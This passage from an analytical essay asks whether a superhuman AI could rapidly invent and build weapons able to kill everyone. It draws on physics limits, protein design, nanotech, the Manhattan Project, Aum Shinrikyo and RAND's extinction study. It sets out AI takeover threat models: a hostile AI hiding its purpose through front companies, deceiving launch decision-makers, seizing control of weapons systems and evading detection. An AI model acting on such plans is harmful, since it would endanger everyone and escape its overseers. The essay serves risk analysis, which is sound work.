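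Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* makes the boldest claim for pure thought. Its people, who have an average IQ of 140, see stars brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. After seven weeks they have collected about four million bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer), which seem to form a picture of another universe. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By then physicists have worked out a good part of that universe's physics, although it has two more dimensions of space than ours.

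Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of what he could see. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. General relativity might not be its leading theory, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

Information theory doesn't rule out design without experiments. Yudkowsky notes that one new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. A thousand perfectly informative bits could therefore be enough to identify one theory among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) equally likely ones. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

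titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that very few of those bits are informative. A photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on tells you nothing, however many megapixels the camera has. After twenty frames of an apple falling at a steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. Many theories fit so little data, and the details that would separate them are too small for a webcam to record.

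For example, in Newton's theory, two apples attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and float half a metre apart, each will move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, which is too little for a webcam to detect. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple does.

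Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, since they don't visibly move towards each other. To explain the fall by gravity, the machine would have to assume that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple lies out of view. It would be simpler to assume that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that things just fall. Physicists needed much better data to choose between such theories. Henry Cavendish built special equipment to measure the attraction between metal balls, and astronomers tested general relativity using tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

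Einstein started from the observation that a person in a closed, accelerating spaceship could not tell the acceleration from gravity. A mind that took this seriously might well arrive at general relativity as one idea among many, which supports Yudkowsky's argument a little. But a machine with a million possible theories, one of them correct, couldn't build anything that required knowing which theory was true.

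A real AI system wouldn't be this short of information, as titotal accepts. It could look up general relativity in a textbook. Using known laws to predict what a new material or molecule will do is harder.

### Calculating what matter will do

Physicists have known since the 1920s the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary matter, and in principle it determines nearly all of chemistry. But every electron affects every other, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. Suppose a computer divides space into *K* points in each of three directions. To describe *N* electrons exactly, it must store about

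*K*^(3*N*)

numbers. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, the computer would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If someone built a computer with a thousand times as much memory, it could handle just one more electron.

So chemists approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the separate electrons with a cloud and estimates how the parts of the cloud affect one another. A cheap version of it takes eight times as long when the number of electrons doubles, while a more accurate method called GW takes sixteen times as long. If the cheap version needs one minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer, the times grow like this:

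| Electrons | Cheap method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the accurate method can be wrong. One common test is to predict a material's band gap, a range of energies its electrons can't have, which determines the colour of an LED, among other things. The faster method can be wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the best version of the accurate method was still off by 8% for diamond, which has a very simple structure. A real sample also contains impurities that aren't included in the calculation.

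*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal's long survey of research on molecular machines, concludes that better theory won't make experiments unnecessary. That seems right as a general rule, though these numbers don't prove it. The exact calculation is impossible, but a clever mind might find much better approximations or use a quantum computer for some of the work. An inventor also doesn't have to predict every material accurately. Researchers already use rough calculations to reject most candidates before making the few that remain, and an inventor who can choose among thousands of materials can pick one whose behaviour is easy to predict.

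The difficulty is greatest for a plan with many new parts that must all work the first time. If a machine has 50 new parts and the designer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all 50 work is about 8%. With 99% confidence in each, it rises to about 61%. An engineer with a workshop would test the parts and replace the bad ones.

### What each side takes from protein folding

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Researchers tried for decades to predict the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. A chain can fold in so many ways that checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in an international contest about as accurately as laboratories measured them, though many people had doubted that a computer would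 solve the problem soon.

Yudkowsky treats AlphaFold's success as a warning to sceptics. In *AGI Ruin* he recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized computers, and says he hears this less often now. AlphaFold found regularities that let it predict a protein's shape without searching through every possible shape or solving the equation for the electrons. Other problems that look impossibly large may have similar shortcuts.

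Sceptics argue that AlphaFold still depended on experiments, because it learned those regularities from work other people had already done. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century, each with a good deal of laboratory work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes the system's strength to specialised data collected over decades.

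Both are right, and together they suggest that a mind can skip new experiments where people have already done enough similar ones. Biology has huge collections of such results. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory used AlphaFold's predicted structures and some older software to find previously unidentified members of a family of RNA-cutting enzymes, as the Innovative Genomics Institute reports. Her team has since used AI to design a DNA-cutting protein unlike any seen before, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. But no such data exist for a technology that nobody has built, and the most frightening inventions in stories about AI tend to be of that kind.

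### Molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the best-known of these inventions in the 1980s. He imagined factories too small to see, with gears, belts and arms that would assemble products molecule by molecule. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a desktop version that would turn simple raw materials such as natural gas into large products with every atom in its intended place. A factory that could build anything could build another factory, so one might soon become billions. If a superhuman mind could design such a machine on a computer, we would have a strong reason to expect rapid destruction.

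Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, criticized the idea in Scientific American in 2001. He argued that a molecular arm would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction, that there wasn't room for these fingers, and that atoms would stick to them. In an exchange published by Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make most of the materials engineers want, such as silicon or steel.

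Drexler's reply shows that molecular machines can exist, since every living cell contains them, but not that his dry, rigid kind can. The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

In the early 2000s, the physicists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a small group in which nearly everyone worked on theory. They planned to build with diamond and similar materials because these are very strong. According to titotal, they expected to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

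In one paper, they studied how to place a single pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. On this scale an arm can't grip and let go, so it must form a chemical bond with the pair and then break that bond. The calculations showed that the pair would attach to the surface, but would tend to come off again with the tool. In simulations with a tool tipped with germanium atoms, this happened four times out of five, and with silicon it happened every time. A later paper used a more detailed simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal doubts that result, and nobody could do an experiment to settle the matter.

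The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. The tip of their microscope kept losing its shape, and to repair it they had to move it to another sample and back. They switched to silicon and eventually made a tiny mechanical switch. Diamond had looked best in the calculations because it is hard, but it was difficult to work with in the laboratory partly for the same reason. A cleverer theorist might well have missed that too.

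Past forecasts of molecular factories put their arrival too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that they would arrive by 2010, and Drexler had roughly estimated 2015. titotal now expects them to take at least 60 years at the present rate, if they come at all. Machines made of DNA and protein have progressed much further. Researchers have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. This progress has come with the molecules on which biologists have the most data.

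But a forecast based on the present rate of progress is a poor guide to what superintelligences could do. Kokotajlo raised this objection in the comments on titotal's survey, and asked whether a million superintelligences could develop a powerful molecular factory within a few years. He put the chance at around 50%, but at only 5% for a factory made of diamond. titotal still guessed that they couldn't. They agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium is very probably possible, and disagreed mostly about laboratories. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences could build an automated laboratory in a year or two with the help of an obedient country. titotal thought it would take longer, that the superintelligences might not cooperate, and that someone in the country would reveal the project.

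Kokotajlo admitted that he had not based the 50% on a calculation, and titotal's answer was also a guess. Both were discussing far more cognitive labour than one mildly superhuman mind could supply. The history of the field is a fairly good guide to what one such mind could do, and it gives little reason to expect a molecular factory within two years.

### The bottleneck sum

How much does faster thinking help if laboratories stay slow? Suppose a project takes ten years, of which four go on thinking and six on building and testing. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, and better designs cut the building and testing to 1/*r* of what it was, the project takes

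4/*s* + 6/*r*

years.

| Thinking speed | Building and testing | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Human | All of it | 10 years |
| 1,000 times faster | All of it | just over 6 years |
| 1,000 times faster | Half | just over 3 years |
| 1,000 times faster | A third | just over 2 years |

At a thousand times human speed, the four years of thinking take a day and a half, so another thousandfold increase would save no more than that. From then on, the total time depends almost entirely on how many tests the mind can avoid. To finish within two years, it must avoid slightly more than two-thirds of them.

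The split between four years and six is only an example. Proving a theorem is almost all thinking, so a fast mind might finish a ten-year proof in days. Testing how a material ages over five years takes five years, unless someone finds a way to speed up the ageing.

The sum also separates thinking from testing, but each test changes what a designer thinks about next. A mind that understood each result better could choose a more revealing test, which is probably the best reason to think that high intelligence would cut the six years as well as the four. But a laboratory can often run many tests at once, and avoiding half of those would save money but hardly any time, so the mind would have to avoid tests that must be done one after another.

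In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this question the marginal returns to intelligence. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when progress is also limited by other things, such as data, human permission and the speed at which cells and animals grow. He still expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of the progress so far has come from a small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or changing living things, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as often.

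The ten-year project would take one year if a tenfold gain applied to it, which would be fast enough for rapid destruction. The six years of building and testing would then have to shrink to less than one. But Amodei is describing a whole field over a decade, with AI systems that work openly and have laboratories, money and willing colleagues. Some of the gain would come from tools those systems had invented several years earlier. A hostile mind starting one secret project would not have those tools yet.

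Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu are more pessimistic about the returns in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into work that needs intelligence and work that needs physical equipment or bodies, and assume that each makes the other more useful. If the physical part grows slowly, the benefit of more intelligence levels off, however fast AI improves. A simple equation with this property is

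output = 2 / (1/*I* + 1/*P*)

where *I* is the amount of intelligence and *P* the amount of physical capacity, both starting at 1. If intelligence doubles, output rises by a third. If intelligence grows a thousandfold, output still doesn't quite double. The equation has the same form as the bottleneck sum, with a fixed amount of physical work that thinking can't remove.

Whether the real economy works like this depends on how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The model also describes output and wages, not weapons. It implies a ceiling, but a single lethal project might need so little physical work that the ceiling hardly matters. People could also expand the physical part by building better laboratories designed by AI systems, although that would take time and attract attention.

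The need for secrecy makes experiments harder for an attacker, because somebody could notice any equipment order or failed test. titotal thinks people would very probably detect and stop an attempt to build molecular machines if they looked for it. An attacker could also test parts of a plan to kill everyone but not the whole plan, so it would have to predict how the parts would work together in billions of different people and places.

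### Better guesses in the laboratory

The best recent evidence on how many tests AI can avoid comes from designing small proteins that attach to other proteins, a common early step in making a drug. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 target proteins. Two Claude models chose where on each target the designs should attach, ran specialised design programs already used in the field, and picked which designs to make. After writing the first instructions, people did little except approve requests and keep the computers running. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 attached, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

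Success rates ranged from 23% to 35% depending on the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. If every design had the same independent chance of success, a laboratory would need to test 23 designs at a rate of 12.5% to be 95% sure of at least one success, but only seven at 35%. Cutting the number of tests by more than two-thirds does not by itself give the ten-year project the time saving it needs, because the laboratory can test all 23 designs at the same time. Better designs save money, but they save time only if they avoid another round of testing, which takes weeks.

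The averages also hide large differences between targets. For one target, up to 90% of the designs worked, while for another the laboratories confirmed none out of 90. On a third, which several expert groups had struggled with, the weaker of the two models succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it published its prompts and data and had other companies do the measuring. The results fit the rule about existing data, because researchers had studied most of the targets for years. The tests also measured only whether one protein sticks to another, which is much less than showing that a drug works in a patient.

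A month later, Anthropic made a larger claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual examples of a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and chose 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats next to one of them, a little like the repeats in CRISPR.

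Biologists already knew of the enzyme. The claimed discovery was that the repeats and a neighbouring gene belong with it. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that Claude's own records show that it spotted the pattern by reading the DNA directly, whereas an ordinary program would have looked only for features someone had specified.

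Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding was essentially his. Scripps News and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) report that he had not yet published his research on the system but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude through a private account. He told CNN that he couldn't show Anthropic had taken his work. He said information about it might have got into Claude's training, but he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic disputes his account.

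Nobody outside the company can yet say who is right. If Mestre's work did reach the model, we learn almost nothing from the case about whether AI can find what humans have missed, because humans had already found this. If it didn't, Claude did in a day a search that Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Either way, Claude searched DNA that other people had already collected and sequenced, so it made faster use of old experiments but still depended on them.

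In both accounts, the slow part also remains to be done. Nobody knows what the new system does. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, human scientists did all of Anthropic's laboratory work. So far they have shown mainly that cells turn the repeats into a set of short RNA molecules. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

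Japanese scientists described the odd DNA repeats now called CRISPR in 1987, and others showed how to use CRISPR as a programmable tool for cutting DNA in 2012. Very few people studied the repeats for much of that time, so a tireless mind with a laboratory might have needed far less time. But it would still have had to find out what the repeats were for, and the first good evidence came from exposing bacteria to viruses and seeing which bacteria survived.

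## What it took to build new weapons in the past

The atomic bomb also began with a puzzling laboratory result. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence that the nucleus of a heavy atom could split. The first nuclear test followed on 16 July 1945, just over six and a half years later. The Manhattan Project is a rare chance to measure how much work it takes to turn a new idea into a working weapon, because the American government recorded the people and money it used.

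### Half a million workers

For more than half of those years, work on the bomb was mostly theory and small experiments. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to trace the project's growth. The bomb was still largely a plan on paper in 1942, but 22 months later, in June 1944, the workforce peaked at 125,310. The first test came more than a year after that. A rich country at war therefore needed about three years from the start of the build-up, while rapid destruction allows at most two.

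Peak employment understates how many people took part, because the construction sites lost 17% to 20% of their workers in an average month. Allowing for this turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, helped make the bomb during the war. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed it, never employed more than a couple of thousand of them at once.

The spending followed the same pattern. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives these costs up to the end of 1945:

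| Part of the project | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,188 | 63% |
| Factories at Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Back-up plants, hardly used in the war | 27 | 1% |

Roughly four-fifths of the money spent on the atomic bomb went on producing its explosive material. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that he deplored the way scientists took the credit, because "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Wellerstein says Germany never came close to a bomb because it never started an industrial programme to build one.

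### Grace's factor of a hundred thousand

Grace had this project in mind when she warned against confusing a person with a society. She says that anyone who expects a mind somewhat better than one person to make even better weapons is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand."

By a rough estimate from the records, Grace's factor is about right as a count of labour. If the workforce grew steadily from August 1942 to its peak, then stayed near 100,000 until the end of the war, the project used about 230,000 years of work, as much as 77,000 people could do in three years. A machine that did the work of ten people would have needed 23,000 years to do it.

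But most of those people were building or running factories, and nobody expects an AI to replace them by thinking. If it only had to replace the scientists and engineers who designed the bomb, the factor would be a few thousand. A few thousand copies of a good enough model could then do that work, and Karnofsky calculates that there could be hundreds of millions of copies. Grace accepts that AI systems could make great progress if together they were more capable than a large number of people. Her inference is sound for one mildly superhuman mind but much weaker for a data centre running many copies.

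The copies would still need the factories. Los Alamos and the other research together took 8% of the Manhattan Project's money, so even if all that thinking had been free and instant, the government would still have had to pay for the other 92%. If inventing a weapon is the easy part, as people sometimes conclude from the fact that most of the effort was production, then extra intelligence helps with the part that was already a small share of the cost.

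A better mind might have made the production cheaper, though. Oak Ridge made the explosive material for the Hiroshima bomb, and Hanford made a different one for the Nagasaki bomb. Someone who had known from the start that Hanford's material would work could have skipped nearly all of Oak Ridge and saved about 60% of the money. But both materials were ready in the summer of 1945, so making only one would have required fewer workers but might not have produced a bomb any sooner.

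### Whether later builders had it easier

Another reply to Grace is that later builders can copy what the first ones had to discover. The Soviet Union is a good test of this because its spies had obtained the American design and everyone knew by then that a bomb was possible. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, more than the American one. The Soviets tested it four years after the American test. The two totals may not count people in the same way, but they don't suggest that knowing the design made the job small.

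Later programmes were smaller. A commenter under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, claims that after 1945 any country with a hundred good engineers could build a bomb, and gives South Africa as an example. The commenter adds that making the material still takes unusual equipment and leaves traces that other countries can detect. The comment is also weaker support for the claim about AI than it seems, because a mind with an idea that no human has had would be building a weapon for the first time, as the Americans were in 1942. It could have the advantages of a later builder only by copying a weapon that people already know about and guard against.

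The project gives one reason to worry about a hidden plot. Many workers had no idea what they were building, and Wellerstein mentions men who died in ordinary construction accidents without learning what the site was for. An AI that hired people through a normal-looking company could perhaps hide its purpose in the same way. However, the government helped keep the wartime secret. Investigators checked applicants, and the FBI filled a sports arena in Washington with its files. An AI would have to keep its secret from the government.

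All of this evidence comes from a weapon that needed enormous factories. Most of Grace's argument would not apply to a weapon that a small group could make in an ordinary laboratory.

### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and educated members, tried to develop weapons that could kill on a large scale. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult also tried to make biological weapons but failed.

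Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the best-known study of why the cult didn't do more harm, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for CNAS, a security research organisation in Washington. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, and traced much of its failure to the way it was organised. The inner circle did the secret work itself, which protected the secret but kept out people with skills it lacked. Orders came from the top, which sped up funding but distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their progress. The police pursued the cult half-heartedly, but even the expectation of a raid disrupted the work.

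An AI would avoid some of these problems. Copies of it with the same aims would be loyal, would know far more science than Aum's inner circle did, and wouldn't fear an angry leader. But a shared blind spot could still mislead them about their progress.

The need for secrecy would hinder an AI at least as much as it hindered Aum. The AI would need people with tacit knowledge of laboratory work, and anyone it approached could report it. A raid could deprive it of its laboratory, bank account and helpers, even though the software itself couldn't be imprisoned. Aum's failure shows that money, degrees and a wish to kill are not enough, but it is only one case, and the group's leaders believed many strange things, so it can't show how well a competent group would have done.

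### Four years as the only nuclear power

A mind that overcame these obstacles would have a weapon nobody else has. To judge how much power that would give it, people who compare AI with the bomb often look to the years when only the United States had one. The monopoly lasted from the American test in July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (dates from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*). The United States also had by far the strongest economy at the time. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a Europe in ruins, a Britain close to financial crisis and a Soviet Union busy rebuilding.

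Christiano guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that a two-year lead would not have been. The United States had a four-year lead and still didn't dominate the world. Eastern Europe stayed under Soviet control, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

The United States may not have taken over the world after the Second World War because it lacked the means. It had used all its finished bombs by the end of August 1945, according to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, although material for a third was on its way. Replies to Christiano say the stock was still below 100 in 1948, and one cites the journalist Eric Schlosser for barely a dozen, most of them unusable. These are forum comments and their figures differ, but they all describe a small arsenal. The bombs also had to be carried by slow propeller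 planes, which the new jet fighters might have shot down. Soviet factories and laboratories were scattered and often secret, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by invading Western Europe.

Early atomic bombs weren't a cheap way to destroy things either. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 (both in 2014 dollars). Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Christiano thinks the atomic bomb clearly overtook conventional bombing only around 1950, when it killed people at about a tenth of the cost. By his account, building the weapon took about four years, and making enough of them to matter took about four more.

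The other explanation is that American leaders lacked the will. Some people urged them to use the lead, and John von Neumann, the genius in Grace's example, apparently wanted a first strike. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among planners, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal. President Truman had ordered the bomb's use once and said he never wanted to do so again. A history excerpted by CrimeReads says he was glad that a civilian commission looked after the weapons, while the secretary of the Army pressed for a decision on using them in a future war.

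American leaders also didn't know how long their lead would last. According to Michael Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts expected a Soviet bomb within four or five years, but Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, a senior science adviser, guessed it would take about twenty. Anyone who believed Groves and Bush would have seen no need to hurry.

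Historians still disagree about how much each reason mattered. George Quester wrote a book on the question, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), and Blackwell writes in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* that Quester examined every hypothesis. The answer matters a great deal for AI because a hostile machine would presumably not share Truman's horror of the bomb or object to striking first. If American restraint was the main reason, the monopoly is poor evidence that humanity would be safe from such a machine.

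A machine would have more trouble overcoming a shortage of means. One of Christiano's commenters argues that the comparison fails because software, unlike bombs, is trivial to mass-produce. Another answers that an AI would "still have to make atoms move" before anything really bad happens. Both have a point, since the AI planners would multiply in a day but would need longer to produce their weapons.

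The American nuclear monopoly is also evidence about domination, which usually requires the other side to give in. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* summarizes their argument that better technology doesn't automatically bring political control. North Korea, for example, resists pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose economies together are a thousand times larger. An attacker that only wanted people dead wouldn't need their obedience. But it could not have killed everyone with the American arsenal of 1946. AI Impacts cites a count of nine bombs built by that summer, five of which had already exploded.

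### How often technology jumps

All these calculations could mislead if new weapons sometimes arrive far earlier than anyone expects. AI Impacts looked for such jumps. Its researchers worked out how fast some measure of a technology had been improving, then calculated how many years of progress at that rate a new invention equaled. If the record had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200, the jump would count as about a hundred years of progress.

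AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 such trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress in at least one trend. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps, about 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. The first transatlantic telegraph cable produced about 2,100 years' worth in the speed of sending a short message, the first long-range ballistic missile about 500 in the speed of a military delivery, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight about 350.

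According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), before nuclear weapons, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power in roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Going from twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times takes about 11 more doublings, which at the earlier rate would have taken some 5,600 years. This is a rough calculation, and AI Impacts' fuller data give the higher figure.

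The bomb also surprised experts. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before 1945, even physicists generally didn't think it was possible. Christiano says the jump was so large because nature has only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. Another jump that large in explosives would presumably require another such gap, which a smarter mind couldn't create.

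Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. But the researchers chose trends that people had suggested as likely cases, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately puts the rate at 4 technologies in 50, and he suspects that even this is too high.

The survey found about one large, clear jump per trend every thousand years. If 200 measures mattered for weapons and each jumped that often, one of them would jump about every five years. Few of those jumps would be dangerous. Grace found that single features of a product, such as a ship's size, jumped more often than measures of how well something does its main job. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since it had far more explosive power per kilogram than earlier bombs but not, at first, more per dollar.

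One case in the survey counts a little against Grace's argument about single minds. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, put in his own money and kept founding companies after the failures. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years. He did it by raising funds and organising other people, which a mildly superhuman mind might also be able to do. Still, the second working cable came eight years after the first, which failed after about a month.

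A jump on one of these graphs can also take a long time to prepare. The 7,000 years of progress in explosives appear as a single step in 1945, but that step took six and a half years of work, and physicists in several countries knew the basic science well before that work ended. Some jumps were even predictable. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour. Grace therefore argues that someone watching both trends could have forecast the jump in speed before the first long-range missile flew in 1957.

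## Whether any means could kill everyone, and how fast

Governments with atomic bombs and long-range missiles can destroy most of the world's big cities within a day, but a great many people would survive. The claim of rapid destruction, in its strictest form, requires a way to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led a study of whether one exists.

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they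 didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

### Three known dangers

The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. If an AI somehow launched them all, the team thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold, dark years that might follow. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland, so each warhead would have to ruin about 4,000 square kilometres, one and a half times the area of Luxembourg.

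Vermeer adds that even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Much less ash than the impact produced could still ruin several harvests and starve billions. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some ancient cataclysms might wipe people out if they happened today. But the species would survive if even a few thousand people did.

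The team thinks AI might help start a nuclear war, but it found "no plausible way" for such a war to end in extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study at length and lists three ways AI could help start one: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the systems without permission.

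Vermeer's team were less sure about disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought a deliberate attack could probably be deadlier, but that communities would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, and the attacker would have to reach those too. The team couldn't decide whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility."

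Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases might, if somebody made enough of them. Vermeer estimates that this would take less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, but making that much would still require a large industry, which the attacker would have to hide from international monitors. Vermeer's team called this "a true extinction threat" but could not say how AI would help to cause it.

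So the hypothesis survived only in part, and the word "conclusively" had made it fairly easy to defend. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you can't see. One in six is a reasonable answer if you're asked how sure you are of rolling a star, because you know of only one. If you're asked whether a star could come up, you might say four in six, because the hidden faces could also have stars. Vermeer's hypothesis is about threats that can be shown to exist, but someone deciding how much to spend on precautions should also consider those that can't be ruled out.

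### Four requirements

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical factories.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

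According to the team, an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. They also thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The second, third and fourth requirements concern carrying out a plan and not being stopped, which are the last two links in the chain. A cleverer idea would help only if it made the plan easier to carry out or harder to stop. For example, an attack that needs one small laboratory is easier to hide than one that needs an industry.

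The first requirement is more open to dispute. Soares expects people to die as a side effect of an AI's other aims. The team answers that none of their three scenarios could cause extinction unless someone intended it. That seems right for those scenarios, but not for an AI that already ran the world's industry and wanted the farmland for something else. But such an AI would have taken control first, and would presumably need many years to use up the planet.

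### The last survivors

As the share of people killed rises, the number left falls slowly enough that even extreme figures leave a lot of survivors.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999999% | about 1 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so the third row, with 8,300 survivors, is close to the boundary between recovery and extinction. Their chances would depend heavily on where they were. Most would never meet if they were scattered around the world in ones and twos, but they would already be a working community if they all lived on one island.

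Past epidemics suggest the second pattern is more likely. Covid-19 reached most countries within a few months, but Kiribati, Tonga and Samoa closed their borders and had no outbreak until 2022. In 1918 American Samoa kept out infected ships and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa let one dock and lost about a fifth of its people. No enemy was trying to get past those quarantines. A hostile AI could target an island that had closed its harbour, but it would need a way to get there and would face people who were on guard.

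Killing most people may therefore take much less time than reaching the last survivors. Suppose an attacker kills nine-tenths of the people still alive in each round. The first round kills about 7.5 billion, but it takes ten rounds to get down to the last person. Ten rounds would take ten months at one month each, but two and a half years at three months each, which is too slow to count as rapid destruction. Later rounds would probably take longer, because the people left would be the hardest to find.

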